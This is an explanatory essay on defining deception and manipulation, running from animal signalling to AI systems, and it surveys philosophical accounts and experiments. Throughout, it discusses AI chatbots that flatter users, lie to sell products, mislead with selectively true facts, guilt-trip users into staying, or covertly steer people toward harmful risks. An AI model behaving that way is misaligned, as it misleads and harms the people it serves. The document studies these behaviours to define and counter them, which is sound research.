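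Functions can come from people's intentions as well as from evolution. A screwdriver's function is to drive screws because someone made it for that, even if nobody ever uses it. Likewise, Bill Clinton's statement that he "did not have sexual relations with that woman" had the function of misleading because he intended it to mislead. On this view, intentional deceit is one kind of deceit, and the intention account is wrong only in treating it as the only kind.

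Under this definition, whether a behaviour is deceptive depends on its history. Suppose a sudden mutation causes many animals in a population to misuse an existing call. Gregory McWhirter, a philosopher who defines deception partly as using a message differently from the rest of the population, would have to count this as deception if the callers gained and the listeners lost. Artiga and Paternotte compare it to a collective error, because the misuse did not spread because of its effects. It could become deceptive later if selection preserved it because of those effects. They think this could happen quickly, since a trait's recent history can be enough to give it a function.

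Their definition does not say what misinformation is, so it does not solve the firefly puzzle. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, come closer to solving it. They treat deception as a kind of mimicry, in which one thing partly copies another and has the function of producing the same mental state, except that the state is now false. They use "mental state" broadly enough to include simple perception. The predator's flash puts the male in the state that a mate's flash would, but there is no mate, so the flash counts as deceptive whether or not his beliefs have improved on balance.

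### People who do not know what their behaviour is for

In *Deception and Self-Deception*, the philosopher Vladimir Krstić (2025) applies the account to human beings. He holds that something is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. On this view, people can deceive without intending to, but never by accident or mistake. Steffi's honest mistake about the Friday talk is therefore not deception, because the function of a sincere report is not to mislead.

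Krstić takes his notion of function from Justin Garson's theory of *selected effects*. On this theory, the function of something is whatever it did in the past that helped things of its kind multiply or last better than their rivals. Zebra stripes have the function of deterring biting flies, because striped zebras came to outnumber plain ones by deterring those flies. Connections between brain cells do not reproduce, but learning strengthens some and lets others fade, so they can acquire new functions within one lifetime.

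Garson also holds that a thing's function is its nearest effect. On this view, the heart's function is to beat, and blood circulation is a beneficial result. (Other philosophers, including Artiga, argue that some functions are more distant effects.) Krstić uses the distinction between function and result to explain how someone can deceive unknowingly. When a snake plays dead, the function is to mislead predators, and the result is that they leave it alone. Likewise, a person may know and want the result of their behaviour without knowing that its function is to mislead.

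Krstić's most striking example is the women in Renaissance Venice who used belladonna, a poisonous plant, to widen their pupils, which was considered especially beautiful. Later research found that people's pupils widen when they look at someone who arouses them. If that is why wide pupils attract, the women were creating a false impression of arousal and benefiting from it, though they only wanted to look beautiful. Krstić compares them to the female firefly, for whom the flash is just a way to make food come down. He thinks the women were probably blameless, and calls them deceptive but not deceitful because he reserves "deceitful" for people who intend to mislead.

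The example depends on a theory about why men like large pupils, and a defender of the intention account could accept that theory and still say that the women misled their admirers without deceiving them. Krstić answers the charge of begging the question by showing that Skyrms's and Birch's definitions support his verdict, but those definitions also leave out intention, so they add little independent support. His stronger argument is that people often feel tricked when they learn that someone has been putting on an act to be liked, even if the person meant no harm.

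### From evolution to training

Training gives a model's behaviour the kind of history that can give it a function. To make a chatbot more helpful, developers commonly collect people's ratings of its answers and adjust the model to give more answers like those that scored well. If raters score an answer highly because they wrongly believe it, training reinforces that kind of answer because it misled them, and misleading becomes its function. This can happen even if the developers wanted only accurate answers, the raters did their best, and the model has no wants at all.

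Simulated organisms have behaved much like the hog-nosed snake. The earlier of two surveys called *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) mentions some that learned to play dead in a test meant to eliminate the fast-replicating ones.

This changes the verdict on some test cases. In Selective truth, it was hard to find an intention to mislead if the system had learned only which facts go with which votes. On the function account, even that system deceives its readers if it kept choosing those facts because they gave people a false impression that won their votes, but not if the facts won votes by informing people. The deceptive case is like the firefly's, except that the system gains votes rather than food.

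The Agreeable assistant may be deceptive for a similar reason, if training rewarded its flattery because people believed it. In Steered route, the function of misleading could come from whoever wrote the rule about billboards, or from a learning process that kept certain detours because drivers took them for the quickest way home. Someone who knows that the chatbot in Caring companion is software isn't deceived about that, but "I exist solely for you" might still have the function of misleading if the developers kept it because other users believed it. In Shifted taste, the recommender's function is to hold the viewer's attention. Nothing in the case suggests that it does so by misinforming anyone, so it is not deceptive, however much it changes what the viewer wants.

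The firefly example also suggests that an AI system can deceive even if it is usually accurate. If a chatbot is right five times out of six, people have reason to act on what it tells them, which is why the wrong answer can mislead them.

### Four definitions for AI systems

Researchers have adapted these ideas to AI in several ways. Kenton and colleagues start from Searcy and Nowicki, while Park and colleagues ask what outcome the false beliefs serve. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, sets a minimum requirement for being able to deceive. The later *AI Deception*, by Boyuan Chen and colleagues (2025), has the most elaborate definition, which includes a signaller, a receiver and a sequence of steps over time.

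| Definition | What happens to the other party | What it does for the system |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Acts as would be right if a signal, or a silence, meant something that is in fact false | Lowers its loss, raises its reward or serves a goal it has acquired |
| Park and colleagues | Systematically forms false beliefs | Promotes some outcome other than the truth |
| Dung | Forms false beliefs | Helps it achieve its goals |
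| Chen and colleagues | Forms a belief at odds with the system's own, and acts rationally on it | Brings an actual or potential gain |

Kenton and colleagues extended the original definition to include silence, because people expect an assistant to cooperate. Biologists mostly study signals between rivals or potential mates, who do not owe each other information. Kenton and colleagues also count white lies as deception, because they would want to know that a statement is false even if the falsehood is good for the user.

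Park and colleagues leave the goal of producing false beliefs out of their definition of deceit because it is controversial whether AI systems have goals. They look instead for false beliefs that occur too regularly to be a coincidence, in a pattern that makes sense given what the system's training promoted, such as winning games or pleasing users. For judging risk, they think it is enough that people would call the same pattern of behaviour deceptive in a human.

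Dung does mention goals, but as Thormann explains, a system has a goal in Dung's sense if saying so helps to explain or predict what it does, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to the goal. Many systems will meet this condition, so Dung then describes each of them by its position on five dimensions: skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. A poker program and a general chatbot might both be capable of deception but differ greatly in skillfulness, which is how likely they are to succeed at it. This seems a sensible way to avoid arguing about borderline cases, since the practical question is often how well and how readily a system deceives, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular answer was deceptive.

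The definition of Chen and colleagues is not purely functional, because it compares the receiver's belief with the *signaller's* belief. They say that it avoids attributing intentions to the model, but anyone applying it still has to find out what the model believes, which is the problem that the functional account was supposed to avoid. They add that the receiver's belief may be true. Suppose a chatbot represents a business plan as bad but praises it to please the user, and the plan is actually good. The user ends up with a true belief and could still count as deceived. Elsewhere in the survey, they describe deception as causing false beliefs, which is easier to apply.

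Their most useful contribution is a way to tell when a false output has stopped being a mere error. A model may invent a reference because it has no real one to give. The invention may happen to impress the user, which is still only luck. Chen and colleagues would call it deceptive if it had three features:

1. the model does it more often when it pays more;
2. it recurs in similar situations and grows stronger over time;
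3. it changes what people believe and do, in a way that leads to the gain.

An experimenter can look for all of these from outside the system, for instance by varying how much it gains from a falsehood. They also help classify the Agreeable assistant, which, like Frankfurt's bullshitter, was indifferent to the truth. Chen and colleagues say that a bullshitter's gains are incidental, whereas a deceptive system has a dependable way of gaining from false beliefs. By that standard, a chatbot whose flattery reliably brings users back is doing more than bullshitting.

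### What could benefit a chatbot

An animal benefits from a trick if the trick helps it leave more descendants. It is much less obvious what would benefit a language model. Most of these definitions use benefit to distinguish deception from error, so we need to settle this before we can apply them to a model.

Kenton and colleagues suggest looking for the benefit in the scores that the model's training improves. They think this makes AI easier to study than animals in one respect, since biologists struggle to measure fitness but developers choose the training score and can look it up. It also suggests a remedy, because developers can change what they reward even though nobody can eliminate every error. Alternatively, the benefit might be progress toward a goal that the model has acquired, which can differ from the one its developers trained it for. Developers would have to infer that goal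 from how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) instead defines the benefit by the prompt. It counts a misleading output as beneficial if a trusting and rational person who acted on it would serve the model's instructions.

A behaviour's function can differ depending on whether we judge it by the prompt or by the training score. Suppose a shop instructs a chatbot to sell its most expensive kettle, and the chatbot falsely tells a customer that the cheap one is out of stock. The lie serves the prompt. But if the developer had penalised such lies in training, it would lower the training score, and anyone judging by that score alone would have to call it an error, which is plainly the wrong word.

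A more basic problem is that training usually ends before customers use the model. A firefly's tricks keep affecting how many descendants she leaves, but once developers stop adjusting a released model, nothing it tells a customer changes its score, unless the developers use the conversation to train it further or to train a successor. One response is to count potential gains, as Chen and colleagues do, although almost anything might be a potential gain. It seems better to follow Artiga and Paternotte and ask why the behaviour survived training. Rewards then matter only as part of that explanation, and we don't need to say what is good for a chatbot now.

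### By-products of training

Looking back brings its own difficulty, because training also leaves habits that nobody rewarded for their effect on people's beliefs. These are like the thump of the heart. Park and colleagues include among their examples of deception a language model that repeats the common misconception that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis. A model learns to say this by predicting text that people have written, and it scores just as well whether or not anyone believes the claim. The user's false belief plays no part in explaining the habit, so misleading is not its function. Cited error belongs with this example if the chatbot is only repeating what it learned from the forums. (Whether the function account can exclude errors as reliably as its defenders hope is a further dispute.)

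Flattery is harder to classify. Two groups of raters might both give high marks to a chatbot that praises their business plans, one because they believe the praise and take it for good advice, the other because they see through it but find it pleasant. Training on either set of ratings could produce exactly the same chatbot. With the first set, the flattery would persist because it misled raters. With the second, it would persist because it pleased them, and any false beliefs among later users would be a by-product. Judged strictly by function, only the first chatbot is deceptive, even though the two behave identically. A customer who sinks their savings into a bad plan could not tell them apart, and Chen and colleagues' three features would not distinguish them either.

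This is at least a real weakness, and some will take it as a refutation, but the distinction has a practical use. Better-informed raters would fix the first chatbot's training but not the second's. A developer could find out which problem it has by showing the same answers to people who know the plans are bad and checking whether they still prefer the praise. This resembles Ward and colleagues' test for intention, but it examines the training process rather than the model. People outside the company would rarely have the ratings they need to run it.

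Some actual raters probably believe the praise, while others merely enjoy it. Birch requires only that selection maintained a strategy "at least in part" because of the exploited response, so the flattery would be deceptive even if most raters saw through it. Artiga and Paternotte don't specify in their definition how much of the explanation the misleading has to supply.

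## Deceit judged by its effect on the person addressed

Tarsney defines deceit by a statement's effect on the person who receives it, regardless of the system's aim or how it came to behave as it does. On this effects account, an AI statement is deceptive when it tends to lead people away from what they would believe if they were better informed and had time to think. If someone loses their savings because a chatbot praised a bad plan, the harm to them is the same even if the praise was a by-product of training.

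### What the definition has to do

Tarsney wanted a definition of deceit that could support stricter rules for AI, and set three requirements for it. First, it has to cover more than false statements. A politician who says that "some people may have to pay higher taxes", knowing that everybody will, says nothing false. The oracle at Delphi also said nothing false when it told King Croesus that he would destroy a great empire by going to war, because the empire he destroyed was his own. Second, the definition has to work without attributing beliefs or intentions to the system. Third, it can't rely on the beliefs or intentions of a developer or user instead.

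The third requirement, which most clearly sets the account apart, is that the definition must use the addressee's own standard rather than the truth or the evidence. Suppose a chatbot counted as deceptive only when it led people to beliefs that the evidence does not support. It could then conceal vaccines' side effects to convince people that vaccines are generally safe without counting as deceptive, because the evidence supports that belief. A similar rule about choices would let it exaggerate the benefits of exercise to get people to be more active. Tarsney thinks we would ordinarily call such behaviour deceptive or manipulative. To separate well-meant deceptions from malicious ones, developers or regulators would in practice also have to make disputed judgments about rationality and the good.

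The addressee's own standard is what she would endorse under *semi-ideal conditions*. A person is in these conditions for a question or choice if:

1. someone has presented her with all the available information relevant to it;
2. she has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is.

Information is available if humanity as a whole has access to it, for instance on the public internet. Philosophers often appeal to what people would think under ideal conditions, but Tarsney's conditions are less ideal in four ways. The person has seen only public information, not every relevant fact. She may not have learned what that information shows. She may also reason badly, and she has limited time.

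These shortcomings are deliberate. Nobody can find out what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of someone would believe, so anyone who claimed to know could pass off their own opinions as that person's. But an experimenter could give a real person a large file of information and a week to study it, then ask what she believes.

Tarsney then gives a pair of definitions:

- A statement is *deceptive* about a question if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs about it further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.
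- A statement is *manipulative* about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from the behaviour she would endorse under those conditions.

A "statement" can be an output of any length. A deceptive statement only has to *tend* to mislead, so it can fail to mislead a particular reader, whereas deception on the traditional definition has to succeed. The word "endorse" allows for cases where informed people have different reasons from uninformed ones. For example, someone who has read every record on a used car may see no need to pay for an inspection, but she can still think that her uninformed self should.

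### How far is "further"?

Suppose Joan is deciding whether to lend a friend money for a café. She puts the probability that the café will survive two years at 0.30, and under semi-ideal conditions she would put it at 0.60. If a chatbot's statement raises her estimate to 0.50, the statement is not deceptive, because it moves her closer to 0.60. A statement that lowers her estimate to 0.20 is deceptive, and so is one that raises it to 0.95, because both leave her further from 0.60 than she was at 0.30.

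At 0.88, the verdict depends on how we measure distance. By simple subtraction, Joan is slightly closer, at 0.28 away instead of 0.30. She is further away by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure that compares whole sets of probabilities. Tarsney suggests that a standard measure like this could be used more generally.

To see why, imagine fining Joan according to how unlikely she thought whatever turns out to happen. The fine is small if she expected it, and grows without limit as her probability for it approaches zero. The divergence is the extra fine she should expect for using her own estimate instead of the semi-ideal one, supposing that the semi-ideal one is right. If her estimate is x, the extra fine is

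0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ x) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ (1 − x)).

For 0.30 this gives 0.416 − 0.224 = 0.192, and for 0.88 it gives −0.230 + 0.482 = 0.252. At 0.88, Joan gives the café only a 0.12 chance of failing when she should give it 0.40, and the formula penalizes that kind of overconfidence heavily.

| Joan's estimate | Simple distance from 0.60 | Divergence | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (no statement) | 0.30 | 0.19 | – |
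| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | No |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.38 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.56 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.25 | Depends on the measure |

For choices, Tarsney only ranks the options. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make someone choose an option that, from a semi-ideal point of view, she would consider worse than what she would have chosen without it. Suppose Joan lends only when she thinks a business has at least a 0.75 chance of success. A statement raises her estimate from 0.30 to 0.88, so she makes a loan she would otherwise have refused. From the semi-ideal point of view, her estimate would be 0.60 and she would think the loan unwise. The statement is therefore manipulative, even if it doesn't count as deceptive when measured by simple subtraction.

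This account is lenient in one respect because it compares the result with what would have happened without the statement. If a chatbot has the facts to bring Joan to 0.60 but stops at 0.50 because that suits its owner, it does not count as deceiving her. A shopping assistant that talks someone out of a terrible laptop and into a mediocre sponsored one does not count as manipulating them, because it improved their choice, even if a much better laptop cost the same. We could instead compare each statement with what an honest adviser would have said, but then someone would have to decide what an honest adviser would say.

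### What happens to the test cases

In Cited error, the chatbot's answer is deceptive because a user who checked the public Unicode list would reject it. Whether it is fair to call an honest mistake deceptive is a separate dispute. The messages in Selective truth are deceptive if they tend to move readers away from what those readers would think if they also saw the omitted facts. Judging this doesn't require knowing how the model chose its facts, but the same true message could mislead one reader and inform another.

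The Agreeable assistant can deceive both of its users. Suppose each would give the business plan an even chance of success after studying it. If the assistant's agreement moves the optimist from 0.8 to 0.9 and the pessimist from 0.2 to 0.1, it deceives both, because each ends up further from 0.5. If its agreement leaves their estimates unchanged, it deceives neither. This standard is more lenient here than Carson's amended definition.

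In Steered route, the detour is manipulative only if the driver would think it worse than the route they would have taken without the app, so it is not manipulative if the driver would otherwise have got lost. In Caring companion, the chatbot's message may be manipulative without changing any belief, if it keeps the user talking when they would, on reflection, rather have logged off. This test is hard to apply to Shifted taste, partly because a list of videos is hardly a statement and partly because the recommender may have changed the values the viewer would use to judge the list.

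### Truthfulness as a simpler standard

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard that is easier to check. AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as such. An assessor would consider the information the system had and what current systems can do, but not why it made the statement or how anyone reacted. The standard could vary by subject and rise as systems improve.

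They decided against a rule prohibiting only harmful falsehoods because someone would have to trace the consequences of each statement, which is difficult and expensive. They also decided against a rule of honesty, under which a system may say only what it believes, because enforcing it would require a way to identify the system's beliefs. And if training rewards a system both for honesty and for saying something false, the system may come to believe the falsehood, and could then say it without breaking the rule.

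Evans and colleagues also want AI systems not to mislead with true statements, but they consider that aim too vague to enforce, so the messages in Selective truth would meet their standard. They suggest that users can guard against such messages by questioning a truthful system further, which they call *truthfulness amplification*. A user who suspects a slanted account can ask whether a day of independent research would significantly change their mind, which is close to Tarsney's test. The user could also ask whether an independent firm of auditors would judge the last three minutes of conversation misleading. A system that has to avoid negligent falsehoods could not lie in reply, and refusing to answer would look suspicious.

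Tarsney thinks this is useful but not enough. People who receive an advertisement or a campaign text usually can't question it. A capable system might also win so much trust that nobody thinks to ask, or give an answer that misleads without being negligently false.

People seem slow to ask whether a chatbot is manipulating them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them toward something harmful, such as taking big financial risks. After the third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by labels on its manipulative replies. Even in that group, only 1.1% of messages asked whether the chatbot was manipulating them, although the count includes messages from before the notice. They disputed what it said about six times as often as they challenged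 its motives.

*Trilemma* (2026) examines how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task. The agents' deception relied mostly on true facts. Agents that misdirected others often labelled their own behaviour honest because they had invented nothing. If a user asked such an agent whether it had misled them, it might sincerely say no. Asking what an auditor would say is better, because the answer doesn't depend on the agent's own idea of honesty.

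Developers can also ask for such admissions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to follow its answer with a confession about that answer, which is rewarded only for honesty. Models often confess to misbehaviour that they hid in the first answer. When a confession fails, it is usually because the model was confused or did not realise it had made a mistake. A model would presumably also fail to confess to a slanted account that it believed was fair.

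### Measuring misleadingness

Researchers could apply Tarsney's definitions directly in an experiment. They would record what people believe about a question before and after reading the AI's output, and what they endorse under the best available approximation to semi-ideal conditions. They would repeat this for many people, questions and choices, perhaps with prompts that encourage the system to persuade. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model. Models are also easy to retrain into new variants, some of which may mislead even if the original did not, and nobody could test every variant this way.

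In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in the UK research political topics with either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost the same amount in both groups. In a further study of 1,711 people, it made no difference whether the researchers told GPT-4o to be persuasive, to support users' existing beliefs, or neither.

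This is reassuring about everyday factual questions, at least for models from 2024. But the researchers scored beliefs against the facts, not against what each participant would endorse. Participants also spent an average of less than 20 minutes researching two topics, which falls well short of semi-ideal conditions.

A stricter experiment would also have a problem. If the same person reads the chatbot's message and then the full file, the message may affect how she reads the file. If different people read the message and the file, researchers can compare only averages, and a message that strengthens a belief in half its readers and weakens it in the other half might look harmless. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) recommends measuring the direction and size of belief changes, rather than just whether people accept an answer, but those measurements don't show what any one reader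 would have endorsed.

Auditors can avoid most of this work if they stop using the addressee's standard. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, defines deception as "material conversational misrepresentation". Graders look for it using a transcript and any facts and documents supplied for the purpose. The definition includes omissions that create a false impression but leaves out intent, because graders cannot determine intent from a transcript. However, this method again relies on an outside judge, which Tarsney wanted to avoid.

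### Adding context and disclosing sources

Tarsney would leave most of the checking to *defensive systems*, which are AI models trained to detect misleading output and supply the missing context. Developers would train one by rewarding it for notes that change readers' beliefs the way sustained inquiry does. They would need to run the expensive experiment only once for each generation of AI. A defensive system could also flag a company or campaign that regularly sends out misleading material.

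Governments could require such notes, companies could agree to use them, or a charity could offer them as a browser plugin. Tarsney would want very strong assurances of political neutrality before the notes became compulsory, for instance through training feedback collected from a random sample of the population. Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Community Notes*, review a human counterpart already used on social media, in which users write the context shown beside a post. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes extending such notes to misleading content anywhere on the internet.

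The other remedy is *extreme transparency*. Some laws require a label saying that a machine wrote something. Tarsney would add the exact version of the model, the prompt, and the full, unedited output. Readers could then check whether a campaign had quoted an honest model selectively. Companies could enforce the rule by keeping records of what their models produce, but enforcement would be much harder if many people could run powerful models themselves.

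Experiments give these remedies some support. In the trial by Smith and colleagues, the labels named the tactic in each reply and the hidden motive it might serve. People who saw them moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those who did not. But the labels came from a plan that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to make before replying. When the researchers had a language model identify tactics from the text alone, its answers hardly matched those of human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other.

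That is a good argument for disclosing prompts, since a prompt can reveal a motive that is hard to detect in the text. It is less encouraging for defensive systems that must rely on the text alone. The trial had no honest chatbot for comparison, so it does not show whether such labels would also make people reject good advice.

General warnings seem much weaker. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a flattering chatbot. A banner saying the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner saying it might validate them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less, but did not reliably reduce their certainty that they were in the right or make them more willing to repair the relationship.

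Tarsney expects defensive systems to have a natural advantage, even over more capable opponents, because it is generally easier to lead people toward what they would believe on reflection than away from it. A misleading system also has to keep its falsehoods consistent. The experiments of Costello and colleagues do not show such an advantage on average. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points when arguing for them and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, also moved people substantially in both directions.

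However, after a second conversation rebutted the false claims, people GPT-4o had misled believed the theory less than they had at the start. This is encouraging for corrective notes that appear soon after a misleading statement, but the participants had also learned that the first chatbot misled them, which would make most people suspicious.

### When the informed person is wrong

A standard that allows for bad reasoning can give odd results. Suppose a man thinks there is a 0.60 probability that the Moon landings were faked, and would raise that to 0.90 after studying the evidence for a week, because he would treat every document as part of the cover-up. On Tarsney's definition, a chatbot deceives him if it uses good evidence to talk him down to 0.30, but not if it uses nonsense to talk him up to 0.85.

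Tarsney could reply that most people are not like this, and that the alternative is to let someone else decide who reasons well. Corrections worked in the conspiracy experiments, which gives the first reply some support, although the participants had been unsure, not committed believers. We could avoid the odd verdict by asking what a typical reader would endorse, but then we would no longer be using the man's own standard.

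Public information can also be wrong. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and acid. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium was often responsible. An AI system that had worked this out earlier and told patients would have moved them away from what they would have endorsed after reading the medical literature. Tarsney could ask the system to publish its evidence, which would then become part of what informed people consider. Evans and colleagues would let it disagree with the experts as long as it admitted its uncertainty and said that most of them disagreed. Because assessors also make mistakes, Evans and colleagues want them to treat many of their rulings as provisional.

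Secret information causes a worse problem for Tarsney's definition. Suppose a carmaker's unpublished tests show that a car's brakes fail, and its sales chatbot has access to the results, but every public source says the car is safe. If the chatbot tells a buyer that the car is safe, it moves her toward the belief she would endorse on public information, so the definition doesn't count the statement as deceptive. It should, because concealing a known defect clearly cheats the customer. The negligent-falsehood standard does better because it depends on what information the system had. Tarsney could repair the definition by adding the speaker's own information to what the addressee is assumed to know, though investigators would then need access to that information.

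Tarsney claims only to keep paternalism to a minimum. The proposals do not ban misleading advertisements or political messages, and they rely on people to respond reasonably once they have heard the other side. But if the notes were compulsory, speakers could no longer choose what to leave out, and listeners could no longer avoid views they would rather not hear. Tarsney thinks the speed of AI progress may justify this, because misleading messages could do great harm before people learn to distrust them. Notes on all AI-generated content also seem less objectionable than notes that a government or company attaches only to content it dislikes.

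Someone still has to compile the file. All the public information about vaccine safety would take years to read, so the compiler must decide what is relevant, what comes first and how long the file needs to be. These choices can steer a reader much as the messages in Selective truth do. Compiling a file is easier than judging truth, since a file can include both sides and critics can ask to add to it. But two fair-minded compilers could produce different files, and a statement might count as deceptive when judged against one file but not the other.

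## Manipulation as the wider category

Several of the test cases don't fit any account of deceit well, because false belief isn't their main problem. In "Shifted taste", the system changes what a viewer wants. In "Steered route", it changes where a driver goes, and in "Caring companion", it keeps a lonely user talking. Tarsney handles such cases by separately defining statements that worsen people's choices as manipulative. Many writers go further and treat manipulation as the main category, which includes deceit.

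In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, Irving wants Tonya to do X instead of Y and has failed to persuade her with reasons. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty for preferring Y, or put her in a mood in which X seems more appropriate than it is. Only the exaggeration clearly involves telling her something false. The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested used guilt in a similar way, with questions such as "You're leaving already?", which contains no false statement. Flattery, as in Agreeable assistant, is a common way to charm someone. Widening the category to manipulation helps least with the test case Cited error, because a chatbot that repeats a mistaken forum post isn't putting any pressure on the user.

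Calling these cases manipulation only helps if we know what manipulation is. The common definition, influence that is neither force nor rational persuasion, is too broad. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, cites the philosopher Robert Noggle's point that people who dress up for a job interview use neither force nor rational persuasion, but don't seem to be manipulating anyone. Philosophers have proposed several ways to narrow the definition, which lead to different conclusions about AI systems.

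### What makes influence manipulative

Perhaps the most influential proposal is that manipulation is *hidden*. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. The proposal fits many digital cases, because people can't resist or consent to an influence they don't notice. The driver in Steered route, for instance, doesn't know that the billboard affected the route.

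However, some manipulation is open. An estate agent bakes cookies before a viewing to make the house smell homely, and the buyers may know why. Some subscriptions take one click to start and an exhausting series of steps to cancel, and customers who give up usually know what the company is doing. Klenk adds that the hidden-influence account may put the burden on the wrong people. If manipulation stops being manipulation once the victim sees it, the obvious remedy is to train victims to be more alert, but it might be better to regulate the companies.

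The account also has to specify whether what is hidden is the aim of the influence, the psychological mechanism, or how the message was produced. If it is the last, any unlabelled AI-written text, even an accurate bus timetable, is manipulative.

Allen Wood's account of manipulation instead centers on *subverted rational choice*. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports his view that coercing people means leaving them only one acceptable option. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint has reasoned well about a terrible situation, whereas a manipulator interferes with the reasoning itself.

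Klenk objects to the related idea that manipulation bypasses reason. People accept most of what others tell them without conscious deliberation, and they choose familiar brands by rules of thumb that often work well, but nobody has manipulated them. Charm and peer pressure can also be manipulative without seeming to bypass reason. Wood's word "subvert" avoids part of this objection, because a patient who trusts a reliable doctor without much deliberation hasn't reasoned badly. But to apply Wood's word, we need to know what good reasoning would have been.

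Noggle and Anne Barnhill answer that question with *ideals* for belief, desire and emotion. Beliefs should be true, for example, and fear should be in proportion to the danger. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Noggle originally held that a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the *manipulator* thinks are the norms for these states. Barnhill instead looks at whether the influence makes the person fall short of the ideals, and adds that it typically does so against their interests. This explains what is wrong with the companion app's farewell. A person who feels guilty about closing an app feels more guilt than the situation calls for, and loses an evening because of it.

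Ideals for desires are harder to state. If a recommender shifts someone's taste from cooking videos to videos of quarrelling celebrities, we would have to decide whether the new taste is worse. Noggle's version avoids that decision because its standard is what the manipulator thinks, but it then applies only if the manipulator has opinions about taste.

Marcia Baron treats the manipulator's attitude as central, but doesn't require a plan to trick anyone. In her view, manipulators intend to get someone to do or believe something, and have too little concern for that person as an agent who makes their own decisions. They may just be reckless about the means they use, and need not think of themselves as manipulating anyone. This describes some companies well. Managers who tell an automated system to find whatever farewell messages keep users online may never have thought about making users feel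 guilty, but they have an aim and don't much care how the system achieves it.

Klenk's own account is close to Baron's. He holds that manipulators aim to be effective but don't choose their means in order to reveal reasons to the other person. He first called this carelessness but now prefers "indifference", because manipulators often plan very carefully and are careless only about whether the other person sees good reasons.

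Klenk uses automated A/B testing to show why he doesn't require an intention to trick anyone. A company shows different versions of a web page to different visitors, and software keeps whichever version sells the most. The winning page may well contain a trick that nobody thought of or wanted. This is hard to call manipulation on Noggle's account, but it fits Klenk's, since the page won because it was effective and not because it gave customers reasons to buy. Another version of Klenk's account looks at the *function* of a means of influence instead of anyone's intentions. For example, the function of a "watch next video" button is to get people to watch the next video, not to reveal reasons for watching it, so the button counts as manipulative on Klenk's account.

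That verdict seems too harsh for something as minor as a button. The account also has trouble with job interview clothes, which candidates choose for their effect. Klenk could say a suit reveals that the candidate takes the job seriously, but then a great many other things would reveal reasons too.

Suppose, in Selective truth, that a language model picks a true fact for a particular voter because it predicts that the fact will win the vote, and the fact happens to be an excellent reason to vote that way. The account still counts the message as manipulative, because the quality of the reason played no part in the choice. Some will find this absurd because the voter is now better informed, but that was luck. The same model would have sent a bad reason, or a picture of a dog, if it had predicted that would work better.

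### Manipulation without intention

Most of these accounts began with human manipulators. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks whether we can apply them to a system's outputs even when no human user intended the influence. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson argue in their paper *Manipulative Machines* that we can, if we add the right condition. They also give a short version of the argument in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*

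People often say that Instagram's algorithm manipulates them. If manipulation requires an intention and the algorithm has none, they are wrong or speaking loosely. The simplest way to make them right is to drop the requirement of intention and count as manipulation any influence on someone's beliefs, desires or emotions that bypasses rational decision-making.

This makes manipulation far too common. If Jane mistakes a streak of mud for a crack, the mud has given her a false belief but hasn't manipulated her. Counting only the influence of people and machines wouldn't fix the problem. Suppose Daniel meets someone, and the encounter gives him an overwhelming desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. That person has directly influenced what Daniel wants, in a way that bypasses his reason, but hasn't manipulated him.

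Pepp and her co-authors therefore add the condition that a feature or piece of behaviour is manipulative only if it occurs *partly because it tends to have that kind of influence*. Mud tends to look like a crack, but that isn't why the mud is there. If a buyer had smeared it on to get a lower price, that would be why, and we would say that the buyer had manipulated Jane. Likewise, the behaviour of the person Daniel met tends to make people want a drink, but that isn't why the person behaved that way. Instagram's algorithm, by contrast, shows people certain posts partly because such posts tend to keep them looking.

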